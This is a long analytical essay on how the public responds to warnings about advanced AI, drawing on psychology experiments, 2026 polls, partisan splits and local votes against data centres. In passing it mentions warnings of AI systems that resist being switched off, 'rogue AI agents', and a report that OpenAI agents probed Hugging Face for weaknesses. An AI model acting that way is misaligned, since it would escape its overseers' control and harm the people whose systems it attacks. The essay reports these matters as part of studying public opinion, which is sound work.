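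If this explanation is right, telling people the true figure should make them do more without making them more afraid. The experiment on imminent danger and social norms gives it only partial support, because information about norms worked only alongside a message that made climate change feel imminent. That result is consistent with the view of psychologists such as Weber, whose work on both subjects treats fear and beliefs about other people as compatible. It also suggests that the two might be hard to separate because people look at each other before deciding how worried to be, as they do in a room filling with smoke.

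The misjudgement is as large as it appears only if the 69 percent who said they would give up 1 percent of their income would actually do so. Telling an interviewer this commits no one to paying, and some would surely change their minds when asked for the money. People who guessed 43 percent may have underestimated how many of their neighbours would say yes, but come closer to the share who would pay.

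## What the mechanisms predict about warnings of advanced AI

Some researchers and campaigners expect warnings about advanced AI to leave the public as calm as warnings about climate change seemed to in 2006. Advanced AI means systems at or beyond human ability across most intellectual work, including systems that nobody has built yet. The argument is roughly this:

1. Warnings about advanced AI describe an abstract danger without precedent, which people know only through arguments and probabilities.
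2. Warnings of that kind raise little alarm.
3. The public response will therefore be muted, whatever the true risk.

If the conclusion is right, the public's calm is not evidence about how dangerous AI is, because people would react the same way whether or not it was safe.

The first premise fits some AI risks better than others. Job losses are a statistical harm, because no one can tell from a rise in unemployment which workers lost their jobs to AI. Human extinction would be a single event that killed everyone, so its victims are known in advance. It resembles a statistical hazard only because warnings often express it as a probability. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) mentions a frequently cited figure of 5 percent, the median estimate in a survey of machine learning researchers.

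### An early version of the argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, made a large part of this argument about global catastrophes in general in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008). He drew on studies of people who live on flood plains, who seem to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. Dams and levees stop the small floods, which apparently makes people careless, and average yearly damage rises. Yudkowsky concluded that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never experienced it. He also thought that the idea of extinction puts people into a "different mode of thinking", in which someone who would never hurt a child says that perhaps the human species doesn't deserve to survive.

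Applied to AI, the flood studies suggest that someone whose worst experience of a chatbot is a wrong answer may assume it can do nothing worse. Fixing the common faults could have the same effect as building a dam, if users take the absence of small failures as a sign that there will be no large ones.

But the essay also contains evidence against the second premise. Yudkowsky describes a study of business students who were about to travel to Bangkok. On average, they would pay $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, $13.90 for cover on both flights, and $7.44 for cover on the whole trip. A specific danger can evidently frighten people more than a general one that includes it. Suppose that AI could cause a catastrophe in seven independent ways, each with a 10 percent chance. The chance of at least one is:

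1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52

A warning that covers all seven scenarios describes something five times as likely as any one of them, but a detailed story about one scenario might cause more fear. So how abstract the danger seems depends partly on who describes it.

### Predictions from each mechanism

| Mechanism | Feature of advanced AI or of the warnings | Predicted response |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from experience | Safe daily use and no past catastrophe | Calm |
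| Identifiable victims | Future victims have no names, but a few present ones do | Calm about extinction, stronger feelings about present harm |
| Underestimating exponential growth | Ability that grows faster and faster | Calm until late |
| Limited attention | Competition from wars, prices and healthcare | Low salience |
| Shifting baselines | Visible change within a few years | Less calm than about climate change |
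| Discounting | Forecast dates only a few years away | Less calm than about climate change |
| Dread | Loss of control and deaths on a huge scale | Alarm |
| Reaction to agents | Systems that act by themselves | Alarm if they seem hostile, trust if they seem helpful |
| Vivid images | Killer robots in films | Stronger feelings, but perhaps less belief |

Counting the rows does not settle the question, because one strong mechanism could outweigh all the others, and nobody has measured their relative strength for AI. The second premise is plausible only to someone who considers just the mechanisms that produce calm.

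The best reason to expect calm about these warnings is probably that people have already used AI safely. In the button game that Barron and colleagues studied, a warning had much less influence on players who had already pressed the risky button safely many times. People who have used a chatbot for years are in a similar position, but their safe record is even weaker evidence than the players' was, because the odds in the game never changed, while warnings about advanced AI mostly concern later and more capable systems.

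*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,041 British adults of working age took part, testing the effect of using generative AI. Using the technology did not make people feel more at risk, and it improved their attitudes to it. The study was about automation and policy preferences, so it did not test whether safe use makes people less afraid of a catastrophe.

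Dread, by contrast, should increase alarm about advanced AI. Weber expected people to stay calm about climate change because gradual warming seems familiar and controllable. Warnings about advanced AI describe machines that people may be unable to switch off, and deaths on a scale that, among other technologies, only nuclear weapons bring to mind. On Weber's account, such a danger should trigger the affective system. The effect of novelty is less clear, since Fox-Glassman and Weber found that perceived risk fell as hazards became more unknown. In a survey published in 2019, before most people had used a chatbot, GovAI found that Americans rated harmful consequences of AI as tied for least likely among 15 global risks.

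A full nuclear war has never happened, but the 1983 film *The Day After* affected public opinion about nuclear weapons. This is evidence against the claim that unprecedented dangers cannot frighten the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) replies that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that millions still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. The reply is a good one and fits what Slovic found about nuclear waste. It also makes the prediction that the public will stay calm about advanced AI much less secure, because a single disaster clearly caused by AI could supply the pictures that warnings now lack.

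For now, most pictures of advanced AI come from fiction. The experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) thought that popular culture had polarised views of AI and distracted people from what the technology could do. Trippenbach and colleagues think that films such as *The Terminator* help audiences imagine a loss of control but make it seem like a matter for superheroes. Similarly, British viewers of *The Day After Tomorrow* came out more concerned about climate change but less inclined to expect it in their lifetime.

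### AI as an agent

Many warnings about advanced AI describe a system that pursues a goal and resists attempts to stop it. Climate change has nothing comparable, so if Gilbert was right that people are especially sensitive to enemies, AI should alarm them more. This prediction assumes that people see AI as an agent and that seeing it as one frightens them.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether agent-like wording changes people's views of AI in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* The 718 American participants answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages about either large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or recommendation systems (which suggest films and products). In the pages on language models, some participants read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while others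 read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

The researchers compared the two versions using Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. On 12 of 13 outcomes, including whether humans might lose control of AI, the data favoured the hypothesis that the wording made no difference. The result for the remaining outcome, whether AI would match human teachers, was inconclusive.

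This is fairly good evidence that a few human-like verbs do not frighten people. It is weaker evidence about the effect of agency, because both versions were neutral explanations of familiar products, and people who have talked to a chatbot may already think of it as an agent, however an article describes it. A better test would hold the harm constant and vary whether the system worked against people's attempts to prevent that harm. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that human-like descriptions may make speculative AI agents easier to picture, but says their causal role still needs research.

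Agents can also be friendly. The review warns that people may give AI systems too much authority or become emotionally attached to them. Gilbert's man with a stick was frightening because he was plainly hostile. The AI agent most people meet, however, is a polite assistant that helps them write emails. If people judge future systems by this assistant, seeing AI as an agent could make them calmer.

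### Progress that people can see

AI has improved too quickly to be a slow hazard in the way that a warming climate is. Moore and colleagues found that people seem to judge the weather against that of two to eight years earlier. If people judge AI in a similar way, and some measure of its ability doubles at regular intervals, then:

apparent improvement = 2^(*L* ÷ *d*)

*L* is the age of the baseline in years and *d* is the doubling time. If the baseline is five years old, the middle of that range, and, for illustration, capability doubles every year, the latest systems always seem 32 times as capable as normal. British temperatures rise by only about 0.13°C in five years. A short memory can therefore hide warming but not rapid AI progress, although people may come to see rapid progress itself as normal.

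Fast AI progress removes one reason for calm, because people notice it, but they may still not feel threatened. A warming climate does harm as it warms, while a more capable AI system is mostly more useful to the person using it, so someone can be astonished by each new system without fearing the next one.

Trippenbach and colleagues also expect people to underestimate how fast AI will improve. They argue that scenarios such as *AI 2027*, which describes rapidly accelerating progress, feel unrealistic because people have a poor sense of exponential growth. If they are right, the public will stay calm for most of the period when precautions are easiest to take, and will then be surprised by how fast AI improves.

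### Forecasts for 2026, 2030 and 2060

If delay makes people calm, an early date for advanced AI should worry them more than a late one. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this in March 2024 with 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to threaten jobs in a wide range of professions, from software engineering to nursing. The forecast date was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. A control group received no date.

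*Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025) reports that forecasts with shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss, nor did they increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or funding for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that read forecasts, they found that reading one raised concern about unemployment caused by technology but had no effect on policy preferences.

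UC Merced's news article, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), gives two conflicting accounts of how the forecast dates affected worry. It first reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but later that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry, perhaps because it seemed more credible. The abstract contradicts the first account and is compatible with the second. Even so, a significant result for 2060 alone would not show that a distant date worries people more than a near one. If the four groups were equal in size, the experiment could reliably detect a difference in worry between two dates only if that difference was at least about 0.16 standard deviations, so small differences could easily have been due to chance.

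Worry about losing a job is closer to alarm than a rating of how serious a problem is. But the forecasts barely changed people's expectations of when jobs would disappear. The 2026 group may have stayed calm because they did not believe the date, in which case the experiment did not make the danger seem closer to them. The experiment also concerned unemployment, so it is only indirect evidence about warnings of extinction.

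Zhang had found something similar in three earlier experiments, described in the Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019). Making people more aware of automation raised their concern but did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it. In the British experiment, by contrast, people who used generative AI became more supportive of progressive social policy without feeling more at risk. Neither result fits the idea that worry moves people to support a remedy, although the two studies asked about different policies.

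Beliefs about jobs may also have changed since 2024. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found that American workers, on average, saw a 20 percent chance of losing their jobs to generative AI within two years. People who already see such a risk may react differently to a forecast than Menon and Zhang's participants did.

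### Extinction headlines and present harms

Critics of extinction warnings fear that the stories are so gripping that people will neglect the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Campaigners who find the warnings ineffective have roughly the opposite worry. If the critics were right, the warnings could hardly be too dull to have an effect.

Hoes and Gilardi tested this distraction hypothesis in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten all the items in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content rather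 than tone.

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They had these effects on how people rated the present harms:

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
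| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they occur | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occur | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven changes was in the direction the critics feared. It narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment and did not recur in the larger third experiment. The distraction hypothesis therefore looks wrong, at least for people who have just read a few headlines.

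The experiments are less informative about alarm because participants rated capability, likelihood and impact, and none of these ratings directly measured worry. Participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones and about equally significant if they occurred. Gilardi says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that people are "much more worried" about present risks than about future catastrophes. But someone can think a cold much more likely than a house fire and still worry more about the fire. For the same reason, the results are consistent with the evidence against a finite pool of worry but do not strictly test it.

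Other studies also suggest that warnings can change people's judgements quickly. Hou and colleagues gave 97 people a packet of articles about severe dangers from AI. Afterwards, participants rated AI's effect on society less favourably and had less confidence in safety testing. The questions about testing differed before and after, which could explain some of the drop in confidence. Participants' views on whether humans might lose control of AI did not clearly change, although many of the warnings centre on that fear.

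At a public talk and discussion at Harvard, the median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). This audience had chosen to attend and was already unusually worried. People who were less familiar with the subject beforehand tended to change their estimates more (the correlation between familiarity and change was −0.38), so a talk might also influence people who wouldn't choose to attend one. None of these studies followed people long enough to find out whether they stayed worried or acted on their worry.

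Surveys that ask about several AI risks at once also give little support to the distraction hypothesis. *Study Report*, by Travis M., surveyed 403 Americans about 16 concerns, from deepfakes to superintelligence, and found that people who worried more about any one of them tended to worry more about all the others (the average correlation was 0.48). These correlations compare different people, so they have the same weakness as the Argentine farmers' ratings.

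The wording of a question can create a conflict where there is none. In *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence wave 2*, agreement with the view that AI raises ethical problems averaged 1.4 on a scale from −3 to 3, but fell to 1.0 when the statement contrasted those problems with speculative risks.

Extinction warnings could still divert money or officials' time from present harms without changing what the public thinks. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that attention to present harms has held steady or grown as people have talked more about extinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* treats the effect on funding and regulators as an open question, which experiments with headlines cannot answer.

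### A contest between messages

Trippenbach and colleagues asked which warnings about AI would do most to make people act. They work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they wrote the paper to help campaigners. They regard extinction as a real danger and want to "mobilize at least some groups of the public to demand action" on AI. Before presenting their test, they argued that concrete warnings would work better, so they had a stake in the result.

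In October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question displayed four messages, and the person chose the most and least compelling. A simple score for each message is:

score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown

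Messages about jobs ranked first on average, and messages about children also did well. Existential risk ranked last. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The method forces people to choose, so some theme had to come last. Every question adds one "most" and one "least", so a message can have a negative score even if everyone finds it frightening. The result is good evidence that these three extinction messages were less compelling than the messages about jobs and children, but not that they failed to alarm people. The study did not measure fear, compare readers with people who had seen no message, or check whether anyone signed a petition or contacted a politician.

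Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the poor result to the abstractness of extinction, but their other results only partly support this explanation. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about inequality, although inequality is much closer to most people's lives. One of the least popular messages was a first-person story about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real. It was vivid and personal, but people may have found it odd or hard to believe.

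They also suggest that people avoid messages that remind them of death. But by their own account, searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots, including that of teenager Adam Raine. These stories were about death, yet they seem to have led people to look for more information. They also had a named victim and a company to blame, so they fit several of the explanations for alarm. Searches for "AI extinction" had stayed very low through years of prominent warnings.

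Even the most compelling theme, job loss, may not produce much action. People in focus groups cared a great deal about losing work to AI but rarely connected it with politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position.

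## How the public has responded to AI warnings

Most Americans tell pollsters they are worried about advanced AI, which contradicts the simplest version of the prediction, that people would say they are not worried despite the warnings. It is harder to tell whether their concern amounts to alarm. Long-run, comparable opinion data on AI is also rare, according to Our World in Data, because most surveys provide only a snapshot.

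### Stated concern since 2021

One of the few long series comes from the Pew Research Center. Since 2021 it has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give these figures for the share who were more concerned:

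| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Almost all of the overall rise came between 2022 and 2023. In that period, ChatGPT became widely known and prominent researchers signed public warnings about extinction, so the rise could reflect the product, the warnings, or both. Overall concern then stayed level for three years while AI systems improved a great deal, possibly because people came to see rapid progress as normal. But between 2023 and 2026, the share rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64.

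The survey question is about AI in daily life, not advanced AI. People can also become "more concerned than excited" by losing excitement, without becoming more concerned. The share who were more excited than concerned fell from 18 percent in 2021 to 9 percent in 2026.

Most young adults use chatbots, so their growing concern seems to count against the idea that safe daily use keeps people calm. But their experience may not have felt harmless, because they were as likely to say that chatbots hurt their creativity as to say that chatbots helped it. In 2026, 73 percent of them also expected AI to leave the United States with fewer jobs within 20 years, up from 61 percent in 2024. Neither concern is about catastrophe, so safe use could still make a catastrophe seem unlikely to them.

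An essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, reports polling by its author that points the other way. The voters who use AI most are more optimistic about it, and the share of people who say AI makes them feel worried has fallen over three years to about four in ten. That question comes closer to measuring felt worry than Pew's, which asks people to weigh concern against excitement.

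### The polls of September 2026

In September 2026, several pollsters asked directly about AI harming humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll of 2,064 American adults in which 17 percent said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38 percent very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

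These figures look much higher than the median estimate in the survey by Coleman and colleagues, which was a 5 percent chance of human extinction from any cause within 100 years. The results may still be compatible. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent could reasonably call that a moderate or even a significant risk, and a median of 5 percent is consistent with a minority being nearly certain. But it is unclear what probability people have in mind when they choose these words, so the polls are better evidence that Americans take the danger seriously than that they expect it to happen.

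YouGov found that 75 percent of 1,287 UK adults were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, although only 29 percent were very concerned. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that seven in ten people in the UK worried about AI's effects on the economy, and one in five thought AI would cause civil unrest.

When Quinnipiac asked Americans which concerned them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. This fits the idea that people fear enemies more than accidents, since a malicious person with a powerful tool is close to Gilbert's man with a stick. It fits less well with the idea that a machine acting by itself is enough to frighten people. However, respondents had to choose, and some of the 52 percent may have been very worried about autonomous agents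 too. Misuse is also more familiar, since criminals already use AI.

Polls found broad support for more caution from AI companies, but the level of support depended on the options offered. When Politico asked people to choose between pausing development and continuing it, 48 percent chose a pause and 31 percent chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent preferred to slow down. People who would have accepted a slowdown probably split between pausing and continuing in Politico's poll, which did not offer that option.

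### What people had heard before the polls

These polls are poor evidence about how people respond to an abstract warning, because they followed several weeks of unusually concrete news. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, had called for slower AI development, as had Elon Musk. Quinnipiac introduced its results by mentioning recent warnings about rogue AI agents. The Express Tribune covered the Politico poll on the same day it reported that OpenAI agents had searched for weaknesses in Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, two months before a major hack.

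A warning is more believable from someone who stands to lose money by giving it than from a campaigner. In Politico's poll, about half of respondents thought AI leaders who warned of human extinction were sincere, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing. Yet 74 percent of respondents in Quinnipiac's poll had little or no trust in those leaders. People can believe a company's warning while doubting that the company will act on it, which gives them more reason to worry than either belief alone.

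If September's news had caused the concern, earlier polls should show much less of it. The closest they have to a common question is whether AI is developing too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a figure for February, YouGov (2026) for two polls in the spring, and Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) for a September poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC.

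| Poll in 2026 | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February | 63% | – | – |
| YouGov, 9–11 May | 71% | – | – |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | – | 71% | 66% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 64% | 76% | 54% |

The share of respondents who thought AI was moving too fast was already high in February and was no higher after the September warnings than in May. Quinnipiac also found that the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives changed little between March and September, when it was 53 percent. Most of this concern therefore came before the news about rogue agents.

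The questions could still have missed a change in how strongly people felt. Someone who was mildly uneasy about the pace of AI in May and frightened in September would have given the same answer both times. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from 18 to 21 September, is some evidence that feelings were getting stronger.

### Liberals and conservatives

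Between 2023 and 2026, liberals overtook conservatives in worrying that AI would end humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42 to 61 percent among liberals and went from 45 to 44 percent among conservatives.

Democrats and Republicans also seem to have moved apart on the pace of AI. The gap between them was 5 points in YouGov's poll at the end of May and 22 points in AP-NORC's poll in September. Some of that difference may come from the change of pollster, but YouGov also found a wide gap in September, when 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

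Cues from political leaders are a plausible cause of the partisan difference. President Trump had dismissed warnings about extinction and opposed slowing down because of competition with China, so Republican voters heard reassurance from a leader they trusted, while Democrats had a reason to think the government was ignoring the danger. The danger was equally abstract for both groups, so a lack of affective cues is a poor explanation for the difference between them. But conservatives did not become calmer in YouGov's series. If Trump's reassurance affected them, it prevented the rise in concern that occurred among liberals. A survey that questioned the same people before and after a leader's statement would be much better evidence.

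Republicans and Democrats are so far less divided over AI than over climate change, which worries only 6 percent of Republicans a great deal. In Politico's poll, 60 percent of 2024 Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 70 percent of Harris voters. About eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a very or extremely important priority for the government, and the parties hardly differed.

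The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 53 percent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. So did 83 percent of people who expected AI's effects to be very negative, and 43 percent of those who expected them to be very positive. Pessimists are more likely to want more regulation, as Weber's account would predict, but many people who aren't afraid of AI want it too.

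### AI's rank among issues

Far fewer people rank AI among their most important issues than say they are concerned about it, although the figures vary enormously with the question. In an AP-NORC poll before the November 2026 congressional elections, 35 percent of adults counted AI among the most important issues in their vote, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). After the elections, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said that AI had come last in a poll on what drove people's votes, at 1 percent (quoted in Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

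| Survey in 2026 | What people said | AI or a related issue | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, January–July | The country's most important problem, in their own words | Computers and technology: 1% in April, under 0.5% in other months | Cost of living: 8–15% |
| AP-NORC, 8–12 October | Which issues were among the most important in their vote | AI: 35% | Economy: 85%; Iran war: 64% |
| Gallup, 1–19 October | Which issues were extremely important to their vote for Congress | Building data centres: 30% | Iran: 47% |
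| Cygnal (Buchanan's firm), after the election | What drove their vote | AI: 1% | – |

The same person could truthfully give all of these answers, because the surveys with low figures required people to choose a main issue or name one unprompted, while those with high figures let them call many issues important.

Gallup's categories may hide some concern about AI. Interviewers could have recorded "AI will take our jobs" under unemployment, for example. But no more than 3 percent named unemployment in any of those months, so AI's true share cannot have been much higher than recorded. The series ends in July, before the September warnings. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war still led voters' priorities in October.

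In Britain, where people could also choose several issues, those named most often in June 2026 were the cost of living (88 percent), the National Health Service (78 percent) and the economy (70 percent), according to the Office for National Statistics (2026). When asked separately how AI might harm them, 81 percent said it would make it hard to tell whether news was fake, and 77 percent mentioned the use of their personal data without consent.

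### Prices, war and the choice of candidates

Competition from other problems is an obvious explanation for AI's low rank. Prices are a better candidate than the war with Iran, because the cost of living was near the top of Gallup's list all year. The war cannot be the main competitor, because almost nobody named technology in January or February, when at most 1 percent named war in the Middle East. Technology reached its high of 1 percent in April, the same month the war reached 8 percent.

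Voters also had little reason to choose a candidate on the basis of AI. In an AP-NORC poll, 23 percent of adults trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither party. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that only about half of each party's supporters thought their party would handle AI better. Leading the Future, a political network funded by technology investors, backed candidates from both parties.

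A simple model of an issue's influence on a vote is:

influence = *s* × *g*

An issue's influence on a vote can be modeled as *s* × *g*, where *s* is how much the voter cares about the issue and *g* is how much better one candidate seems to be on it. Suppose a voter's concern is 9 for AI and 6 for healthcare. If the candidates seem equally bad on AI (*g* = 0) but differ by 3 on healthcare, AI has no influence on the vote and healthcare has an influence of 18. EconoTimes cites a September poll in which 42 percent of registered voters trusted the Democrats on healthcare costs and 22 percent trusted the Republicans, a gap of 20 points compared with 2 points for AI.

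This is a good explanation for the 1 percent in Buchanan's poll, so we can infer little from it about how worried voters were. Buchanan's respondents also put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on. But the lack of a clear choice cannot explain the answers to Gallup's open question, which asks about the country's problems and mentions no candidates. Either people were not thinking about AI when Gallup called, or it did not worry them as much as the cost of living did.

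Weak affect remains a possible explanation, but these polls support it no more than they support limited attention. To distinguish the two explanations, a poll would have to measure how often and how strongly people feel worried about AI. The pattern is not unique to AI, since climate change and Social Security also combine high stated concern with almost no mentions.

Several of the explanations can apply to one person, as they did to Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota whom the Associated Press interviewed. He worried most about losing his own job to self-driving trucks. He compared the larger danger to the film *Terminator* and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Theusch could picture both dangers vividly, but he had no way to do anything about them. According to research on fear appeals, frightening messages are less persuasive to people in that position.

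### Votes on data centres

Data centres, the buildings that house the computers on which AI and other online services run, gave some Americans something to vote on. On 3 November 2026, the side that opposed them won 40 of 41 local contests. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, lists the measures for Ballotpedia, a website that tracks elections:

| Measure | Number | Result |
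|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Approved |
| Partial ban | 12 | Approved |
| Six-month halt | 3 | Approved |
| Other limit or statement of opposition | 7 | Approved |
| Non-binding statement of support | 7 | Rejected |
| Rezoning or other help for a project | 6 | Rejected |
| Review of large developments (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 | Rejected |

By 13 November 2026, voters had limited data centres in 46 of the year's 47 contests (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). Opponents of data centres lost only the vote in Harwood.

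These votes are actions rather than stated concerns, and they can cost a town tax revenue and building work. But the towns were not representative of the country. Ohio held 21 of the 41 contests, and many measures reach the ballot because residents are already angry enough to collect signatures. Nine of the 40 victories were in non-binding votes. The results are good evidence of strong opposition where companies want to build, while a national poll is a better guide to opinion elsewhere. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 72 percent of adults opposed an AI data centre in their own community and 21 percent supported one.

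Opposition to local data centres may have grown quickly, but the two polls that suggest this are too different to establish a trend. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes an earlier Politico poll in which 37 percent supported a new data centre in their area, 28 percent opposed it, and about a third took neither side. Quinnipiac later found 72 percent opposed, but its question specified that the data centre was for AI.

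### Electricity bills or fear of AI

People can vote against a data centre without fearing advanced AI. In the earlier Politico poll, support fell from 37 to 23 percent if the data centre would add $5 a month to people's energy bills, and to 12 percent if it would add $50. The first $5 reduced support by 14 points and the next $45 by only 11, so people apparently objected more to paying anything at all for a data centre than to the amount. Asked what concerned them most as AI improves, 29 percent chose higher electricity costs, 24 percent blackouts and 21 percent job losses.

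Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) attributes the November results to anger over utility costs and pollution, and notes that Black environmental groups had been fighting these battles for years. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) describes a poll in which Americans were more concerned about AI's effects on the environment than they had been a year earlier.

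The partisan pattern of the votes also suggests that voters were reacting to local costs. Liberals are now much more worried than conservatives that AI will end humanity, so if that fear had driven the votes, Democratic and Republican towns should have voted differently. In the discussion Mills reported, Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said that Democratic and Republican areas hardly differed in how they voted on data centres. That comparison is between places, so Democrats and Republicans in the same town could still have voted differently.

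Other people at the discussion thought wider unease about AI had played a part. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centres "soulless" and said that nobody works in them, and some wondered whether the buildings would be used to watch them. Explaining that data centres also run Netflix and satellite navigation did little good, because people replied that those services already worked well. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said voters were angry less about any one use of AI than about a world that seemed to be moving faster and slipping out of their control. Lack of control is part of dread, so this is closer to what Weber thought would alarm people. But Mamo and Buchanan were recalling conversations, and neither could say how many votes the feeling had changed.

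Both explanations fit the psychology of missing cues. A data centre is concrete and nearby, has an owner to blame and raises local people's bills, whereas a warning about extinction has none of these features. Tamilla Triantoro, who studies business analytics at Quinnipiac, said that AI faces a test of public acceptance "when it acquires a physical address". If that is right, data centres supplied the cues that the warnings lacked, but people may have become angry about electricity use instead of the risks the warnings describe.

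A local vote also removes much of the temptation to free ride. One person's ballot is far more likely to decide the result in a small town than in a national election, and the winners get most of the benefit. In Clarksville, Arkansas, 425 signatures were enough to force a vote on each of two ordinances, one of which authorised up to $50 billion in bonds for a data centre. Nobody has an equally direct vote on whether a company trains a more powerful AI system.

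People's private choices about AI also seem to have little to do with fear of catastrophe. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) found that 42 percent of people in Britain deliberately limit their use of AI, largely because they worry about privacy and security.

The wording of some measures is another clue to what voters wanted. Bonatesta reports that voters in Grove City, Ohio, passed a rule requiring developers to seek public approval for any project that would cover more than 50 acres, draw more than 20 megawatts of power or need more than 500,000 gallons of water a day. The rule covers data centres, but it would apply equally to a factory unrelated to AI.
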